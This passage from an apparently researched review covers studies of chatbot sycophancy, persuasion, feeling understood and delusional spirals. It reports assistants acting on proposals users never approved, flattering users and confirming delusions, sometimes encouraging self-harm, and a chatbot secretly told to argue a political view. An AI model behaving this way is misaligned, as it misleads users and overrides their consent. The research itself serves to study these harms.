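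The researchers wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and tested four models with several memory systems. An assistant got credit for a pair of histories only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. The best combination of model and memory system did both for 23% of pairs. When the models had the full record of past conversations, they did both for between 3% and 14% of pairs, so lost records can't fully explain the failures.

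These scores overstate how reckless the assistants were, because an assistant that always asks also scores zero. With one widely used memory system, the Qwen model carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored, so most of its failures must have been of another kind, such as asking again about something the user had already approved. But when Chen and colleagues gave it fuller notes of what the assistant had proposed, it acted without the user's agreement more often, carrying out 53% of the ignored proposals.

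Compared with notes of the proposals alone, notes that also recorded whether the user had accepted each proposal raised Qwen's score from 9% to 34% of pairs, and a DeepSeek model's from 7% to 41%. These models could make some use of the information about acceptance when the notes stated it, but they were bad at working it out from the conversation. All four models tested were small or fast, and the most capable ones might do better.

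A user whose assistant remembers that she hates sales calls has some reason to feel that it knows her, but less reason to assume it has a record of what she has agreed to. Its fluent references to past conversations won't help her tell whether it does.

### Two questions before the answer

Asking a clarifying question is a real grounding act that can improve a chatbot's answer, but it may also change how people treat that answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 adults, who each worked through three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

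Each recommendation covered three matters in about 200 words, and each matter had a firm requirement. Each person saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to fit it herself, learn that she did, and recommend one that she could fit but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by comparing them with the recommendation.

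| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

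People who had answered questions felt better understood, checked less and were more likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right recommendations 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 22 points for the others. So the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations without making them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

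The harm was concentrated on the matters the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in one of those matters, while 43% accepted one with a fault elsewhere, close to the 39% for people who hadn't answered any questions. In their written requests, people also pointed out the fault less often when the assistant had asked about that matter (23% of the time, compared with 37%).

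Ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't differ detectably between the groups. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the matters they had discussed with the assistant were settled, rather than coming to think of it as more reliable. In Clark and Brennan's account, speakers likewise stop checking once they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. The user and the assistant had settled whether she would fit the lock herself, but not when it would arrive.

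The researchers also suggest that people may have looked less closely at a paragraph simply because they liked what it proposed, and their data can't rule this out. The assistant followed the user's own choice on the matters it had asked about, but picked an option at random on the remaining matter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some people recommendations that happened to match their preferences without asking about them first.

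The feeling of being understood was partly accurate. The assistant did take people's answers into account, and they requested changes based on personal taste less often, in 11% of cases compared with 19%. Their mistake was to become less careful about the requirements as well. The assistant's understanding was also very limited. It was a script that asked two questions and inserted matching paragraphs prepared before the study, which was enough to make people feel understood.

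Nobody in the study faced the consequences of a late lock, and people might read more carefully when their own money is at stake. The assistant also wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But its faults resemble a problem from the persuasion experiments, where people accepted false claims they had no time to check. Participants in this study could have checked, but those who felt better understood spent less time doing so.

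### "I understand your perspective"

Chatbots also show signs of understanding when they argue. Dönmez and Falenska's *I understand your perspective* (2025) studied these signs using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The researchers gave three language models posts on social and political topics from the forum and told them they had one chance to change the poster's view. They then compared the models' replies with human comments that had earned a delta, using software that detects nine "social dimensions" of language, such as conveying knowledge, giving support, pointing out similarities and expressing trust in the other person.

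Nearly every reply from the models expressed trust, often in an opening phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second-rarest dimension in the human comments that had earned a delta. Those comments differed from unsuccessful ones mainly by conveying knowledge and similarity more often, and the models conveyed both less often than the successful humans did.

Dönmez and Falenska then showed paid raters 100 posts, each with a reply from GPT-3.5 and a human comment that had earned a delta. Three raters judged each pair, and for 83% of the pairs the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view.

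The raters were guessing about a stranger, so their ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The human comment had changed the poster's mind, but nobody knows what the poster would have thought of the model's reply. The study also used old models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and an early Mistral model), and newer ones may well write differently.

The ratings also cannot show that the trust markers made raters prefer the model's replies, because all the model replies in this part of the study contained them. The raters may have preferred those replies for their clarity or tidy structure. A majority of raters also agreed with more of the model's replies (92) than of the human comments (66).

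Dönmez and Falenska present their results in terms of Habermas's communicative action because markers of trust and support help build mutual understanding. But they measured wording, and communicative and strategic action differ in the speaker's purpose. A model instructed to change someone's view that opens by claiming to understand it looks more like a strategic speaker using the language of communicative action. Saying "I understand your perspective" also makes a claim to sincerity, which on Monti's view a model can't back up.

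Better evidence suggests that such manners add little to persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when it kept its facts but dropped much of its rapport-building. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment on immigration policy that compared a chatbot with human persuaders and a fixed text. People enjoyed the chatbot more and felt that it dealt better with their individual concerns, but all three moved people about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions, with no significant difference.

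These results differ from those of the smart-lock study, where signs of understanding had a clear effect. One possible reason is that people who ask for a recommendation want an answer they can use, and feeling understood lets them stop looking. People who hold an opposing view need a reason to give it up, and being told that someone understands their view doesn't give them a reason.

### Feeling heard by something that wasn't listening

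Feeling heard may matter to people even if it doesn't persuade them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) truthfully told participants whether a human or an AI had written each response. In the first three of their four experiments, people imagined events such as arriving to see their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a response from either a deck marked "human" or a deck marked "AI". In the first two experiments, research assistants wrote the human responses and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones.

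People modestly preferred the human deck, choosing it between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they felt more heard by the AI responses. The difference was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second experiment. It fell to 0.21 in the third, which used human responses selected for their quality, some of them from trained crisis responders. In the first two experiments, people even thought that more effort had gone into the AI responses. Because people chose the source each time, they may have chosen AI for different kinds of events than they chose a person for, which could explain part of the difference.

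The scale averaged how comforted, cared for and validated people felt. None of these ratings measures whether the responder understood the person's situation. In these experiments the responder couldn't have, because the researchers had collected all the responses in advance, yet people still felt heard. The fourth experiment was closer to ordinary life, since 148 people described their own situations and received responses to them. Wenger and colleagues draw the same conclusion from all four experiments.

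Other researchers have separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. In one experiment that Wenger and colleagues summarise, people described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a response from a person or an AI, labelled correctly or incorrectly. AI-written responses made people feel more heard and better understood than human-written ones, and people also rated them as more accurate. But people gave higher ratings to responses labelled as human. A second team gave everyone AI-written responses and also found lower ratings when the responses were labelled as AI.

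The accuracy ratings are the best sign here that the text captured something, since people are good judges of whether a reply fits their own situation. But a reply can fit well by restating what someone has just written. People also felt less understood when a reply was labeled as AI, so the feeling depends partly on who they think is speaking.

*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports mixed reactions to the empathetic manner of a chatbot for coping with stress. One user found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell it was a bot but still felt that it was "trying to be understanding". A few comments can't show how common either reaction is, but the second suggests that people can feel understood by a chatbot even when they know it is one.

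### Arguing back less with an AI

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports that people changed their minds more, and argued back less, when they thought they were talking with an AI than when they thought they were talking with another participant. He and his colleague Jung had people discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies in both groups, instructed to argue against the opinion each person gave at the start. If feeling understood were the main route to persuasion, the AI label should have made the chatbot less persuasive.

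The difference showed in their language. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this matters because arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief.

In pilot surveys, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many explained that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. According to Tomaino, people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with an AI. The survey answers show that many people don't regard AI as a partner in reasoned discussion. They don't settle whether people think a chatbot understands them, since a chatbot could follow every word and still be unable to change its position.

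Three variations support the explanation. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. When people received a single message that they couldn't answer, the AI had no such advantage. Because the researchers changed these conditions themselves, the results are stronger evidence than a correlation between arguing less and changing one's mind.

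The null result of Boissin and colleagues, who compared an "AI" with an "expert", may be compatible with Tomaino's finding despite the apparent conflict. Tomaino's participants compared an AI with someone like themselves, and people may feel freer to argue with an equal than with an expert. His topics were also matters of taste, on which anyone can produce a reply, whereas Boissin and colleagues' chatbot cited facts against poorly supported beliefs. Their conversations also lasted only two rounds, which left little room for argument. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the same chatbot as an AI, an expert or another participant, on both kinds of topic.

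Other evidence is mixed too. In a debate experiment described in the magazine Reason, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. But they formed this belief themselves, so some may have decided their opponent was an AI because it argued well. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers behind another study, reports little evidence that ChatGPT's persuasive effect depended on people knowing it was an AI.

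People who argue back less may still be reasoning well. Someone who defends morning exercise only because another person has challenged it may be protecting her pride, and she might weigh the case for evenings more fairly if she didn't feel she was in a contest. But if she doesn't object, she also loses the chance to find out whether the chatbot's case holds up. Tomaino's experiments don't show whether people listened more fairly or merely objected less, because they didn't sort the chatbot's arguments into good and bad ones. If people listen to an AI more fairly, the AI label should help good arguments more than bad ones, whereas if they merely object less, it should help both about equally.

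Chatbots sometimes change their stated position when challenged, so people's belief that they can't be moved is at best partly right. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) describes experiments by Bozdag and colleagues in which language models changed how far they agreed with a claim after being given arguments against their position. The models shifted on both matters of opinion and misinformation, and more so as the conversation went on. By contrast, MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a model's suggestions for a business case, it defended its original answer more strongly the harder they challenged it.

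How a chatbot responds to a challenge thus seems to depend on the model, its instructions and the subject. In Tomaino's experiments the chatbot was instructed to keep arguing for its side, so people who thought its position was fixed were roughly correct. If they were mistaken, it was in treating this as a reason not to argue, because raising an objection can show a person that an argument is weak even if the chatbot never concedes.

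## Experiments, formal models and chat records on chatbots that agree with their users

When a chatbot agrees with someone, they have nothing to argue against. Suppose a man walked out of his sister's birthday dinner after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether he was right. If he had asked ten friends without telling them his view, and eight had sided with him, he would have some evidence that he was right, because they could easily have disagreed. A chatbot that would have sided with him whatever he had done gives him no evidence, but he may still come away more confident that he was right, even though nobody was trying to persuade him.

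### How training on approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers may reward agreement as well as accuracy. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then adjust the chatbot to score highly with it. The preference model learns to reward both agreement and accuracy, because a rating doesn't record why an answer pleased someone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, adds that most of these ratings capture a person's immediate reaction, so they miss advice the person later regrets. Developers now also train models on written principles and synthetic examples, but human feedback is still a central part of training.

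### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with people who are probably in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. Eleven language models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

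They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an agreeing reply than after a critical one.

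| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Neither a warm tone nor the human label detectably changed these judgements, although people rated the same replies more highly when they thought a human had written them.

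People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on those who saw it as more objective, as one would expect if they were treating that agreement as an independent opinion.

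The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the differences in the table could come from agreement hardening people's views, criticism softening them, or both. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had already judged the participant to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chats. Some of those participants may have been right to feel that they owed no apology.

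### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes, with 3,285 people, that included a neutral comparison. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their view, some with a version that questioned it, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare instead.

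Talking with the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the questioning chatbot did the opposite. People who talked with the agreeing chatbot also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. They enjoyed it more and chose it over the alternative. They saw it as unbiased and the questioning chatbot as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

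The third experiment separated the effect of supporting facts from the effect of validation. Some versions of the chatbot gave facts on the user's side, and others only told users that they had a point. The facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain users' attitudes became, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Facts also accounted for most of the persuasion in the experiments where chatbots argued against people. A user who hears only facts on her own side is in much the same position as the resident who heard five true facts in favour of a traffic charge, except that the user's own opinion determines which facts she hears.

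In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make choices in 30 situations drawn from economics and the social sciences. The AI model's advice was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and gave more reasons for the option they were leaning towards, but on average they moved away from their initial leanings after reading it. Most experts the researchers surveyed beforehand had predicted otherwise.

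One possible explanation is that slanted advice can be less one-sided than a person's own thinking. Someone leaning towards an option has probably already thought of several reasons for it and few against it. If the chatbot then gives her four reasons for it and two against, the two may change her mind more because they are new to her, while she already knew most of the four. In the political experiments, by contrast, the researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm people's views. Ordinary sycophancy may therefore harden opinions less than those experiments suggest, at least when the advice mentions the other side.

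### A rational user who spirals

These experiments involved one conversation at most. To study what might happen over many exchanges, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who makes no errors of logic. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

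1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
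4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for learning from evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact that points towards danger would have a 60% chance of turning up if vaccines were dangerous and a 40% chance if they were safe, so each such fact multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. Suppose she first mentions a doubt about the flu jab, and the chatbot supports it with one such fact. Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%. If this continues, she reaches 77% after three replies, 92% after six and just over 99% after twelve. As she becomes surer, she voices the doubt more often, and so gets more support for it.

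Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did. The other half became sure of the truth, but only because they had happened to voice that opinion more in the early rounds. With an impartial chatbot, the model's settings imply that fewer than 1% of users would ever become so sure of the falsehood. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did.

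Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the user says she doubts that vaccines are safe, a truthful sycophant can support her if at least one of its two facts points towards danger, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she says the opposite, it reports a fact pointing towards danger only if both do, which happens 16% of the time. While she is 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, these average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure, the average passes 50%, and the next reply is more likely to push her further from the truth than back towards it. This can easily happen by chance, because it takes only three more facts on the wrong side than on the right one. If every reply were sycophantic in this truthful way, roughly 15% of users would end up 99% sure of something false, even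 though everything the chatbot told them was true.

### When the user knows that the chatbot tends to agree

In another version of the model, users know how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. They start by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimate the level from how closely the replies follow their opinions. Far fewer of these users spiral. A chatbot that can invent facts misleads them most often when up to half of its replies are sycophantic. Above that level, they notice the sycophancy and stop learning from the chatbot, so their beliefs stay near 50%.

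A sycophantic chatbot that tells the truth is harder to detect than one that makes things up, because the facts it selects look much like those an impartial chatbot might report. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, but it misled naive users less often.

A general theorem of probability limits how badly an informed user can do. Someone who starts at 50% and is right about how her source works has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, so she can exceed it at some levels only by doing better at others. The large effects in the model therefore depend on a false assumption by the naive user, who reasons ideally but believes that the chatbot picks its facts at random. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge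 that some of the remaining increases are small, but point out that even a small increase could affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

Knowing about sycophancy may also help real people less than it helps the simulated user. Chandra and colleagues discuss transcripts in which two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The paper also cites studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others didn't mind it or even liked it.

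The model also leaves out much that protects people. Its user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult, and its sycophantic replies never mention both sides. The rate of sycophancy in real chatbots is also uncertain. The researchers take a rough figure of 50–70% from a study by Fanous and colleagues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in that study changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, so the share of replies that would mislead someone may be much lower.

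### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths have a similar model, in which a chatbot gives examples that fit the user's current guess instead of drawing them fairly from the world. Users' beliefs get no closer to the truth on average, yet each user grows surer of her guess. They tested this with 557 people, using a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, and GPT-5.1 gave them two further examples. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". The example 8, 10, 12 fits that guess, so they learn nothing from it, while 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong.

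Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those who used the default GPT-5.1 did so, about the same as the 8.4% whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The default GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic.

The chatbot's choice of examples seems to have been more of a problem than any flattery. Among people whose chatbot was instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule, if anything a better result than with the ordinary chatbot. A chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 simply because it is the obvious continuation, which would mislead people as the formal model describes, whether or not it counts as sycophancy. The comparison may also make random sequences look slightly better than they are, since more people dropped out of that group, and those who were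 struggling may have been more likely to leave.

### What Claude's users talk about

Experiments can't show how often chatbots reinforce false beliefs in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for such reinforcement in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, which they call "disempowerment potential".

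| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

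The signs in the last column include a user cancelling subscriptions or ending a relationship because of a false belief, or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers looked for these signs in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the last column isn't a subset of the one before it. The count is probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

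If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Milder cases are much more common, and their frequency depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In conversations with potential for reality distortion, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely invented things outright. Claude was most often wrong about what someone else was thinking or feeling. For instance, it told some users that a partner was clearly a narcissist, though it had heard only one side, as had the chatbots in the conflict experiments. In the severe cases, some users said they were being watched or had a divine mission, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually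 sought this validation and built on it, so the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on. The simulated user's distortion grows in the same way, but she doesn't ask for agreement, as many of these people did.

The figures rely on Claude's own ratings of the conversations. More than 95% of these were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" would count as close even if a person had said "mild". The data cover one company's users and show single conversations without what came before or after. Claude also can't check whether a user's partner really is abusive, and if the partner is, agreeing with the user would not distort anything.

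Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief, but the share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, so developers can't detect the problem from their approval.

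A chatbot trained directly on such ratings would probably learn to agree more. But the researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. This neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much. So training on approval need not make a chatbot steadily more sycophantic, though this preference model did little to discourage sycophancy.

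The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even among conversations on the same subjects. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Chat logs from people who became deluded

The most detailed records come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 such users. About half the logs contained a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method for travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another believed OpenAI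 was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers advertised for volunteers who had experienced psychological harm, and obtained other logs through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. They then left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore can't show how many chatbot users become deluded. It also includes no heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show which features of the conversations were unusual. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which may only reflect how popular that model was.

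Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures need care because they count messages that merely restate what the user has said, as 36.3% of the chatbots' messages did. Speakers ordinarily restate things to check that they have understood each other, and good therapists do it too. The chatbots also attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is more telling. They told one user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own 78% of the time, with much worse agreement on some categories.

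The logs are more useful for showing how users and chatbots responded to each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. These results are consistent with the two encouraging each other, but romance could also be a sign that the user was already absorbed and would have kept talking anyway.

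Some replies were dangerous regardless of the conversation that preceded them. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts that users expressed. The sample has too few users to establish how chatbots usually respond to people in crisis, but it shows that safeguards failed repeatedly.

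*DelusionEval* (2026) uses logs of this kind to test newer models. It takes 677 conversation histories from 18 users, has a current model write the next reply, and compares it with the original chatbot's reply. Current models still show behaviours linked to delusional spirals. Because each history already contains many replies from an older chatbot, the test shows whether a new model would interrupt an existing spiral, and a model that fails could still be less likely than the older chatbot to start one.

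### Case reports, lawsuits and the companies' responses

Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases, and that news reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths. Clinicians have described other cases. Moore and colleagues cite a published case study of one patient, and a review of psychiatric notes in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

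Such cases show that a person can become seriously deluded during long conversations with a chatbot that encourages the delusion. They can't show how often this happens, because reporters, lawyers and support groups hear about the people who were harmed. They also don't establish the cause. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may turn to a chatbot because he is already sleeping badly and preoccupied with an idea. People also had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed, and a psychiatric paper from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A chatbot could still worsen such an illness or bring it on sooner, but a single case history can't show what would have happened without one.

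Lawsuits raise the same difficulty, and a complaint also presents only the plaintiff's side. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Transcripts submitted in a lawsuit can be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but a court still has to decide whether its words caused the harm.

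In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. In August of that year, it described changes to direct users in distress to crisis lines and have people review conversations that suggest a risk of physical harm. It also planned to make ChatGPT more empathic. This could work against the other changes, because training models to be warm made them more sycophantic in research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which Chandra and colleagues cite. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18. Anthropic also added restrictions to Claude on mental health matters. Chatbot companies often say they don't design their products to maximise the time people spend on them.

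Outsiders can't easily judge whether these measures work, because only the companies can compare the users who came to harm with the far larger number who didn't. Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Those cases would help researchers distinguish warning signs that precede a delusion from those that are common among people who never develop one.

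## Field studies of persuasion in ordinary use

Only the companies hold full records of how people use their chatbots, so researchers who want to test persuasion in daily life have to build a chatbot and find people to use it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota for such a study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In most earlier experiments, people were paid to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot that argued about it. In this study, participants mostly chose their own topics, and some used a chatbot secretly instructed to bring up a political idea when an opportunity arose.

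### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

The platform worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads. People could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and import a summary of their preferences from a chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so they would get used to the platform. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

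The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), they instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, which means regular cash payments to everyone. They told it to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the idea came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 people did too, but at the end they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone could earn $4 a week for having at least ten conversations.

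Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few voters have firm views, and it has had supporters in both parties. An AI company might also want to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side (95% interval) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
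|---|---|---|
| Three questions on basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys that included one of the three questions didn't detect it in any week. But the comparison favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. Even if only a third lasted a month, as in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, that would be 0.12, still more than three times the covert effect.

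### Too few openings, or too little said

Velez and colleagues found evidence that the covert effect was small both because the chatbot rarely got to make its argument and because the argument did little when the chatbot made it.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered it. The researchers estimate that reaching this share would otherwise have taken eleven more weeks.

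Some of these mentions hedged or didn't take the assigned side. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on people the argument reached, which the researchers put at 0.068 standard deviations. Reaching everyone would only have about doubled the average effect. If the chatbot had reached the same half of the group but moved them as far as the overt conversation did, the average would have been about 0.18, or five times as large. On this estimate, the average effect was small more because the chatbot changed the views of those it reached only slightly than because it reached too few people. The calculation assumes that mentions in which the chatbot didn't argue its side had no effect.

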